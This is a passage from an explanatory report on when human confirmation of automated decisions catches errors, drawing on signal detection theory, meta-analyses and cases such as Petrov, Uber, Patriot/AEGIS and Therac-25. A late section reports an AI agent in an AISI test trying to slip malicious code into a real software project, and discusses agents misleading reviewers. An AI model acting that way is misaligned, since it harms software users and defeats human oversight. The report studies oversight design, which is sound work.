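The only way to know *r* is to have the machine and the inspector judge the same parts separately, then compare their mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes such an audit for hospitals, but notes that it is possible only where someone can establish the right answer, and that a hospital would have to repeat it whenever the vendor updates the software.

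### Ability and willingness to say "danger"

The inspector may overlook the cracks the machine missed because they are harder to see, or because the inspector has become reluctant to call anything in that pile cracked. A correlation cannot separate these explanations, so we need signal detection theory. It assumes that each part gives the inspector an impression of some strength. Cracked parts give stronger impressions on average, but their impressions overlap with those from sound parts, so the inspector needs a cut-off above which to say "cracked". The inspector's ability to detect cracks is the distance between the two groups of impressions, and willingness to call a part cracked depends on where the inspector puts the cut-off.

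The usual measure of ability, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of cracked parts that the inspector calls cracked, *F* is the share of sound parts that they call cracked, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In design A, *H* is 90 percent and *F* is 30 percent, so *d*′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or 1.8. In design B, *H* is 20 percent and *F* is 1 percent, and *d*′ is −0.84 + 2.33, or 1.5. The inspector is only slightly worse at recognising cracks in design B. What has changed is mainly the willingness to report them. (The machine has a *d*′ of 3.7 by the same calculation, so it is much better than the inspector in either role.)

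An inspector told to be more suspicious would find more cracks but also reject more sound parts. Finding three of the five missed cracks, with no improvement in ability, would raise the number of sound parts wrongly rejected from 97 to about 1,060. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that without a cap on false alarms or a penalty for them, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. For the same reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test of checking skill that scores only the errors people find will reward suspicion. It recommends including surprising statements that are true.

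The best cut-off depends on the base rate in the pile and on the costs. The inspector should say "cracked" when the evidence is more likely to come from a cracked part than from a sound one by at least this factor:

(sound parts ÷ cracked parts in the pile) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The passed pile has 1,940 sound parts for every cracked one, so the factor is about 2. The flagged pile has about two sound parts for every cracked one, so the factor is about 0.002, and the inspector should dismiss an alarm only if the evidence favours "sound" by about 480 to 1. The inspector in design A dismisses alarms when the evidence favours "sound" by about 2 to 1.

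According to earlier research, people adjust their cut-off too little when an aid gives its verdict. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test this claim. Inspectors with this habit would be too quick to dismiss alarms and to query parts that the machine had passed.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight in general. The overseer must tell wrong outputs from right ones, so the "signal" is now an error by the machine rather than a crack. This helps diagnose why oversight fails. An overseer who cannot recognise errors might benefit from a sharper image, while one who recognises them but hesitates to object might benefit from a manager who does not punish delays. The paper also extends the approach to unfair outputs, but someone must choose a standard of fairness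 before anyone can say which outputs are errors.

### The machine's own cut-off

The shop can also move the machine's cut-off. If the machine's scores follow the same bell curves, a stricter setting that missed 14.5 cracks would produce about 41 false alarms, compared with 59 in design A for the same number of misses. A more lenient setting with 4 misses would produce about 255 false alarms, compared with 295 in design B. In both cases the shop could get a better result by adjusting the machine and not using the inspector.

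That comparison is sensitive to the bell-curve assumption, and no setting will reveal a crack that leaves no trace in the ultrasound. But the comparison shows that an inspector with less skill than the machine may add little by looking again at the same scan. It is more promising to have the inspector use the magnifying lamp and check the logbook.

The best setting for an automatic monitor changes if a person will review its alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where a monitor raises an alarm and an operator investigates. They modelled the two as noisy detectors with partly correlated errors. Engineers usually chose the setting that best balanced detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for monitor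 and operator together.

A lenient alarm detects more, and an operator can discard the false alarms. But an operator with other work to do may respond to many alarms by giving each one less attention, and then the extra detections are wasted. In a mathematical analysis, Sorkin and Woods found that the performance of the whole system depended heavily on how the alarm setting and the operator's strategy interacted, and that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could bring large gains. The analysis does not tell the shop which setting to use, but it implies that the shop should choose one with the inspector in place rather than simply accept the one that looked best in the vendor's test of the scanner.

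### Two benchmarks

A confirmation step that is meant to reduce errors should meet two benchmarks. The operator and machine together should make fewer errors than the machine alone, since otherwise the organisation is paying for an operator who does not reduce errors. They should also make no more errors than the unaided operator, since otherwise the organisation would do better to switch the machine off.

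"Better" has to be defined by specific errors and the harm each causes. Otherwise, design A would pass the first benchmark on accuracy alone. The comparison should also use the machine's best setting, not just its default.

Researchers say a person and a machine achieve "synergy" when together they outperform either one alone, and "augmentation" when together they outperform the person alone. Gaube and colleagues treat synergy as the most demanding form of effective oversight, because the operator must step in when the machine is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, since a person could do it by copying every answer from a superior machine and contributing nothing.

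### What the experiments found

The most cited evidence on these benchmarks is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 separate effects. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

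On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the system, whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the review had people detect fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate at each task. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. On the birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when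 to trust the machine. If so, human confirmation helps least where the machine most outperforms people, and organisations often buy a machine because it outperforms people.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, as operators do at a confirmation step, combinations performed worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive but too uncertain to establish a gain. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

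*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later synthesis, reaches much the same result with newer systems. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data, and the analysis updates automatically as new studies appear. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and shares almost no studies with the earlier review. As of October 2026 it contained 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the effects allowed the second comparison, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

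In the new data, splitting a task between a person and an AI was associated with better results. Providing explanations was too, at least when the results were compared with those of people working alone. These patterns are exploratory because the studies differed in many ways at once and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

It is unclear how far this counts against human confirmation as a safety check. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to what an inspector does. But many of the experiments scored overall accuracy, which can move in the opposite direction from safety, as the invented shop shows. Some also tested people on as few as 15 images. At the shop's rate of one crack in 1,941 passed parts, a test that small would almost never include a miss.

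Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that including people in high-stakes work may still be desirable, even when AI is more accurate on average, if the people reduce rare but very serious errors. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average does not reliably predict the result in any one workplace. Still, people usually did not improve on a superior machine in the reviewed experiments, so a designer who expects an operator to do so should be able to say what the operator knows that the machine does not.

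### Why people combine evidence badly

Even an operator with useful knowledge may fail to improve the result. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probability estimates, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged the radiologists and the AI against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

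The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate still. Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although they moved their own estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy slightly.

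To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who gives every piece of evidence its proper weight. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26, where the ideal is 1 for each. This is automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also finds it. But automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up better off than before.

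The second mistake, which causes the harm, is to treat the AI's estimate as separate evidence when the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same image. In an illustrative case, a condition affects 10 percent of patients, a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the probability at 60 percent, and the AI gives 30 percent. The AI would usually give a higher figure to an image with such a suspicious shadow, so its 30 percent is a reason for reassurance, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the 30 percent as a separate opinion will instead raise the estimate, because 30 is well above 10. In the experiment, radiologists made this error on average when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, raising their estimates where the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

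These radiologists gave probabilities rather than accepting or rejecting a verdict, so the exact weights may not carry over to a confirmation button. The AI was also an image classifier from 2019. But an inspector who checks a scan the machine has already read can make the same mistake, by counting the machine's verdict of "sound" as an independent opinion when it rests on the same blurred image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid such errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate.

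In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out theoretically when this kind of double counting matters. If the person and the AI draw on mostly different information, even a person who double-counts gains from the AI's advice. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If they share nearly everything, the best option is the person alone while the AI is weak and the AI alone once it is strong, never the person advised by the AI. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

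This supports the shop's plan to have inspectors contribute the part's history and a direct look at its surface. But independent evidence helps only if the inspector still uses it after seeing the machine's verdict. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper that also varied radiologists' access to AI predictions and clinical history, finds that radiologists often do not. Without the AI, clinical history helped most in the cases where it was most informative. When the AI was available, radiologists strayed furthest from the right answer in those same cases. The history should lose some influence, since a good reading of the image leaves it less to add, but it lost about 2.6 times as much as that would justify. The radiologists gave less of their attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction, though they had not become lazy.

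## Establishing whether the operator can check the decision

The radiologists who neglected the clinical history had useful evidence and the skill to read it, but often failed to use it. Other operators lack the evidence, the time or the freedom to object. Any of these problems can cause a low catch rate, and each needs a different remedy, so a designer needs to find out which one is present. The designer can do much of this before the confirmation step goes into use.

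### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person's supervision of a machine is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that the person must meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and what would prevent it.
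- **Self-control:** they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so the same list can be used to judge whether it is fair to blame the person who signs.

Requiring causal power rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. An operator lacks self-control if they have barely slept, or if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

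One condition may be useless without another, as when an operator has the power to intervene but not enough knowledge to use it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed after Boeing added software meant to keep the aircraft stable. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well, as Kahn and colleagues note.

The four conditions are close to true by definition. Someone who knows that a verdict is wrong, can change it, wants to and is in command of themselves will presumably change it. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different amounts. The conditions therefore can't predict how many errors an operator will catch. They are more useful for finding out what is missing, once a designer has turned them into questions with checkable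 answers. For the invented inspection shop, the questions might be:

1. Is the machine's error visible in what the inspector sees?
2. If not, does the inspector have independent evidence that would reveal it?
3. Is there time to use that evidence?
4. Could the inspector judge the part without the machine?
5. Can the inspector refuse without being penalised?

Only one of the first two conditions has to hold, because an error only needs to leave a trace somewhere the inspector can look. The other three must all hold. Suppose that 80 percent of the machine's errors leave a trace, and that each of the other three conditions holds 80 percent of the time, independently. Then the inspector can catch only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the errors. Perfecting any one condition raises this to 51 percent. But if only 20 percent of the errors leave a trace, the inspector can't catch more than 20 percent of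 them, even with perfect skill, ample time and complete freedom to refuse, so it makes sense to start with the worst condition.

### Who monitors and who intervenes

The person who notices a problem may be unable to fix it. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring and intervening as separate processes, and ask designers to specify who does each. In their scheme, an overseer monitors the work, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes and watches the effect. To monitor, the overseer must have the relevant information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

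The scheme has three layers: real-time oversight of individual verdicts, systemic oversight of the machine's performance over time, and a compliance layer in which officers enforce laws and contracts. The layers are roles, so one person may fill several.

Suppose an inspector in the invented shop notices that scans of parts with a new coating look unusually blurred. The inspector can hold the part on the bench, but only an engineer can stop the machine from judging coated parts. If the inspector has no way to tell the engineer, the shop will keep making the same mistake on other shifts. The engineer sees only monthly totals, which don't include the cracks that nobody found.

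Gaube and colleagues turned their scheme into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise was useful in the hiring example, where it showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other, so that neither took responsibility. The researchers did not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

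### Whether the error is visible

Operators can receive a warning without understanding it. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, a computer voice repeatedly told the pilots that the aircraft was in a stall, meaning that its wings had lost lift. According to an analysis cited by Kahn and colleagues, a flurry of other alerts made it extremely hard to recognise what was happening. Checking only whether the cockpit provided the information would have missed this problem.

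To test visibility, the shop could mix scans of parts that the machine wrongly passed with scans of sound parts, then ask its best inspectors to judge them on the normal screen, with the machine's verdict hidden and no time limit. If the inspectors can't find the cracks even when told where to look, the screen probably doesn't show them, and training inspectors to look harder won't help. If they find the cracks only when told where to look, the problem is detection. If they notice the marks but think they're harmless, the problem is interpretation. If they judge the parts correctly without a time limit but not at working speed, they need more time.

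A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If inspectors find none of 20 missed cracks, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 14 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). Even 20 cases may be hard to get, because the shop's better scanner misses about five cracks a year and the shop learns of a miss only if someone finds the crack later. The shop could make cracked parts for the test, but artificial cracks may be easier to see than real ones.

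### Independent evidence: Petrov's false alarm

The best-known example of a person rightly rejecting an automated warning dates from 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch at a Soviet early-warning centre, where his job was to alert the leadership to an American nuclear attack. A new satellite system reported the launch of five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system gave its warning the "highest" confidence (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and there were in fact no missiles.

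Petrov later said he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He also said in interviews that he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. This expectation gave him some evidence that did not come from the satellites. Soviet ground radar offered a more direct check. It showed nothing, but it could not detect missiles below the horizon, so it would have picked up a real attack only some minutes after launch.

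An example with invented numbers shows why a second source is worth waiting for. Suppose the chance of an attack is 50 percent, and that radar would detect 90 percent of real attacks by a certain time. If the radar has detected nothing by then, the chance of an attack falls to about 9 percent. Looking at the satellite screen again would leave it at 50 percent. The usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflecting off clouds, and a second look through the same sensors would show the same reflection.

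Petrov might have decided differently in other circumstances. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles, his reasoning about numbers would have pointed to a real attack. If he had worked in a unit that punished doubt, he might have passed the warning on and left his superiors to question it. At even odds, the decision depended as much on the stakes as on the evidence, because he had to weigh the danger of provoking a nuclear war by mistake against that of delaying the response to a real attack.

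The Petrov case, often cited as proof that a human should confirm such warnings, shows that a person can contribute something the machine lacks. But it is one success, by a man who thought he had an even chance of being wrong, and it is famous because it ended well. We can't infer from it how often other officers would have done the same. A designer would do better to include the radar reading in the procedure than to hope for an operator with Petrov's instincts.

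### Time: the Uber crash

In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.4 seconds before it warned its operator, and the warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the car used up most of the time between detection and impact.

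Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, which made it hard to tell that she was crossing the road. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required emergency braking. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, while the software checked the hazard, because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The software did not alert the operator during that second, although Uber was relying on her to take over.

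| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger and starts a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends and the car warns the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

By a rough calculation, the operator had to see the pedestrian at least 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Braking therefore had to start about 1.1 seconds before impact, and the total is 2.6 seconds if an alert driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react. A warning at the first detection would have left the operator three seconds to spare.

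The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's rules told operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, which is hard to keep up when they may have nothing to do for an entire shift.

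Uber had also weakened the arrangements that might have kept her attentive. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months earlier, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The trade magazine ISHN notes the NTSB's finding that managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. In the terms used by Gaube and colleagues, the managers were part of the systemic layer and the operators part of the real-time layer.

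The same operator might well have succeeded with a colleague beside her, or if managers had noticed her habits and intervened. An earlier alert could have helped, although operators would soon have learned to ignore a car that sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't classify. Uber could also have left on the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which it had disabled while its software was driving. After the crash, Uber re-enabled them and changed its own software. It told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, in which case the operator's attention would not have mattered.

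### When there is no time for a person

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts without asking the pilot for confirmation. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The system can't rely on the pilot to confirm the manoeuvre, because the pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn or may not realise that the aircraft is diving. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014 and has since credited it with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots.

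A count of saves leaves out any harm the system has done. But the pilots in these incidents had not pulled up in time, and asking them to confirm would have used up some of the little time left. If Auto GCAS had required a button press, an unconscious pilot would have died, however skilled.

Auto GCAS also had an easier problem than Uber's car. The ground does not move, and engineers can map it in advance. An unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, while violent braking in traffic can cause a crash. Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment at which a pull-up would still work, when a pilot who had seen the danger would normally have acted already. This keeps false alarms rare without adding a delay once the danger is clear. Uber's software could not distinguish real emergencies from false ones as reliably, so the company handed the hardest cases to a person who had even less time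 to react than the software.

Where an operator can't respond in time, the designer can let the machine act alone if its mistakes are rare or minor enough. Otherwise, the designer can slow the process down, restrict it to easier conditions or decide not to run it.

Operators can also run out of time when decisions aren't urgent. Suppose a proper check of one part in the invented shop takes six minutes. Checking 10,000 parts a year then takes 1,000 hours, well over half of one inspector's working time. If the shop allows only two minutes per part, the inspector will have to skip something, and the shop should decide in advance what to skip. It should also consider whether preventing one missed crack a year, the result in the earlier calculation, is worth 1,000 hours.

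### Ability to judge without the machine

An operator who cannot do the task at all is unlikely to know when the machine has done it badly. Operators need less skill if, like the shop's inspectors, they only hold doubtful parts for a second examination. In some tasks, checking is much easier than doing. For example, a person who could never find a faint crack in an ultrasound image may see it immediately under a lamp once the machine has marked the spot.

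The shop can test this by having inspectors judge a sample of parts without seeing the machine's decisions. Their accuracy on the parts the machine gets wrong matters more than their overall accuracy. The result goes out of date, because people lose skills they stop using.

### Training and organisation: Patriot and AEGIS

Similar weapon systems can have quite different operators. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles and can guide defensive missiles to shoot them down. Both can fire automatically unless someone stops them, or identify a target and wait for a person to order the attack. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used them.

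In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Horowitz and colleagues write that a person had the final authority to fire in both cases, so the confirmation step failed both times. The operators could refuse to fire, but the Army had given them little reason to think they should. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default because incoming ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

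The Navy put more weight on human decisions. Several qualified sailors work together to identify aircraft on the radar, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. If an aircraft did not answer the equipment's radio query, the crew was to seek independent evidence by sending as many of their own aircraft as possible to meet it.

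If the Patriot operators had trained in this way and had another means of identifying the aircraft, they might have held their fire, but the comparison can't establish that they would have. The Army expected to face ballistic missiles, which leave less time than most aircraft do, and there were too few incidents to compare error rates. The Navy manual also told crews that if time was short and they had no correct response, they must assume the aircraft was an enemy. That default protects the ship but endangers any friendly or civilian aircraft whose equipment has failed.

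The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS worked correctly and its data showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. The crew would have avoided the mistake by trusting the AEGIS data, so their error was the opposite of automation bias.

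A Patriot operator needed more reason to doubt the machine, while the *Vincennes* crew needed to read it correctly under stress. Training people to be sceptical would help with the first problem but might make the second worse. It is safer to train operators on realistic cases in which the machine is wrong, as well as realistic cases in which it is right but the circumstances make it seem wrong. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Patriot operators now train on scenarios like those of 2003.

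### Freedom to refuse

An organisation can give operators full authority to refuse and still punish them for using it. In the invented shop, an inspector who reviews the parts that the machine has passed holds 98 a year, of which 97 turn out to be sound. A manager who counts those 97 as mistakes will conclude that the inspector is wrong 99 percent of the time. The inspector will learn to stop holding parts, and the shop will miss the one cracked part that the review was supposed to catch.

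Paperwork can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues observe that accountability may make operators more careful, but that operators who must file a report only when they override the machine may let a doubtful verdict stand to avoid explaining themselves. One remedy is to ask for the same short note whether the operator agrees or overrides, and another is to ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which penalise refusal even if nobody criticises it.

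Conflicting roles may also discourage an operator from refusing a decision. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and make sure hiring software treats people fairly. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager has a reason not to notice the unfairness. Giving the fairness check to someone else would remove the conflict, provided that person can change the shortlist.

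In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. These feelings don't prove that such operators would miss more errors, but an organisation that wants its operators to feel responsible should make sure that they can change the outcome.

It is harder to ensure that operators have good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies research on job design to oversight, says that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions or a conflicting interest. It suggests that satisfying and motivating work makes suitable intentions more likely. For example, an inspector who learns what the second examination found in each held part will at least know that someone examined it.

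Before a confirmation step goes into use, a designer can ask operators what would happen if they refused ten verdicts in one shift. Their answers may be more informative than the written policy, and so may the records of an existing step. If nobody has refused a verdict for a year, either the machine is extraordinarily good or operators don't feel able to object.

### When someone wants a wrong verdict

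In all of these cases the machine's errors were accidents, but an operator may also face an opponent trying to obtain approval. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real public software project, and a human maintainer noticed the code and refused to approve it. AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

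The maintainer had two advantages that many operators lack. They could examine the code instead of relying on the agent's account of it, and nothing would enter the project until they approved it. If the project had accepted every change unless someone objected within a day, the same maintainer could have let the code through by being on holiday. A tired maintainer, or one with hundreds of submissions to review, might also have let it through. We can't tell from a single refusal how often maintainers catch such code.

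An opponent also changes what counts as independent evidence. A scanner's mistakes are not designed to fool the inspector, so a second opinion from almost any other source helps. An opponent seeking approval can give misleading explanations or choose an error that they expect the reviewer to overlook. The reviewer then needs evidence that the opponent can't produce or alter, such as the result of a test that the reviewer's own organisation runs. Even that may not be enough against a more capable agent. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models inside them behave as expected, which makes barriers the main protection and human review an additional one.

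### Signs of failure and possible remedies

| Condition | Signs that it is missing | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The error is visible | Experts cannot find known errors on the operator's screen, even with unlimited time | Provide other evidence, or improve the machine and stop relying on the operator to catch these errors |
| Independent evidence | Everything the operator sees comes from the sensor that the machine used | Add a second sensor, a direct look at the case or its history |
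| Time | Operators find errors in an untimed test but miss them at work, or the warning comes later than a person can react | Review fewer cases, slow the process down, or let the machine act alone if its mistakes are cheap |
| Ability to judge unaided | Operators do no better than chance on cases that the machine gets wrong | Train them, or let them hold a case for a specialist instead of changing the verdict |
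| Attention | Long periods with nothing to do, or operators who look away from the task | Redesign the job, add a second person, or replace watching with an automatic barrier |
| Power to act | The button does nothing, or operators notice faults that only another department can fix | Make refusal stop the action, and name the person who must respond to each report |
| Freedom to refuse | Nobody ever refuses, only refusals require a report, or managers count false alarms as mistakes | Ask for the same record for both answers, and protect operators who raise reasonable doubts |
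| Resistance to deception | The party seeking approval supplies all the evidence | Run separate tests, block the action by default, and add technical barriers that do not depend on the reviewer |

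## Deciding how much of the method the operator must understand

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

When the machine detected a problem, it either suspended the treatment, which forced the operator to reset everything, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P" for "proceed" up to five times before the machine required a reset. The screen often gave the reason only as "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. *The Operator Interface*, a companion piece to the investigation, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration memorandum saying that the operator's manual did not mention these codes and that the maintenance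 manual listed them without explaining them.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The machine paused and showed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on its side listed as "dose input 2". According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed. He had in fact received an overdose, which later simulations put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads; the prescribed dose was 180 rads. He was getting up to find help when she restarted the beam. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. A technician from AECL, the machine's manufacturer, eventually testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low.

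The operator had pressed P after many harmless pauses. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

One more sentence on the sheet might have spared the man the second burst, though not the first: "Malfunction 54 can mean an overdose, so check on the patient and do not proceed." The operator did not need to know about the underlying fault, in which one part of the software acted on her correction while another kept the original entry.

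### Subject, failures and method

An operator can have three kinds of knowledge about an automated decision. Subject knowledge is about what the machine assesses, such as what a crack looks like or how much radiation a patient should get. Failure knowledge is about when the machine tends to be wrong and what its warnings mean. Method knowledge is about how the machine uses the evidence to reach a decision.

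The operator in Tyler knew her job but not how the machine could fail. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, learned one way it could after a second patient suffered an overdose three weeks later. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly. They did this without reading the software, but AECL needed to know how the software worked to repair it.

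People often have one kind of knowledge without the others. In the invented inspection shop, a veteran inspector may know that coated parts scan poorly without knowing why, while the engineer who wrote the scanner's software may never have held a cracked part. The shop should therefore first decide which question it wants a person to answer.

| Question (invented inspection shop) | Knowledge it mainly requires |
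|---|---|
| Is there a crack at the spot the machine has marked? | Subject: what cracks look like on this metal |
| Does this "sound" part need a second examination anyway? | Failures: which coatings, shapes or histories lead to misses |
| Should the shop accept new software that reads scans differently? | Method: what has changed, and whether the vendor's tests cover the shop's parts |

Most operators at a confirmation step face the first two questions. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, is also mainly about failures.

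Understanding the method can help an operator foresee failures before they happen. A list of known failures contains only those that somebody has noticed. After the first accident in Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, so no list from the company would have included that danger. An inspector who knows that the scanner was trained on bare metal can guess, before the scanner has misjudged any coated parts, that a new coating will cause errors.

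An organisation that wants its operators to understand the method may have to accept lower accuracy. A scanner that flags every echo above a fixed height is easy to understand, but it may miss cracks that a more complicated model would find. If the organisation buys the complicated model, inspectors who cannot follow it can only compare its results with their own judgement, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described. Adding an explanation to the screen may make a wrong result more convincing.

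The confirmation rule can also make the problem worse, because once an inspector approves every verdict, managers may see less reason to pay for anyone to learn how the scanner works. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) uses the term "epistemic debt" for a similar development in engineering, where a system's capabilities grow but people's ability to correct and maintain it does not. The term comes from research on programming with AI. Applying it to safety work is a plausible analogy, but nobody has yet measured whether it holds.

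### A warning for test pilots

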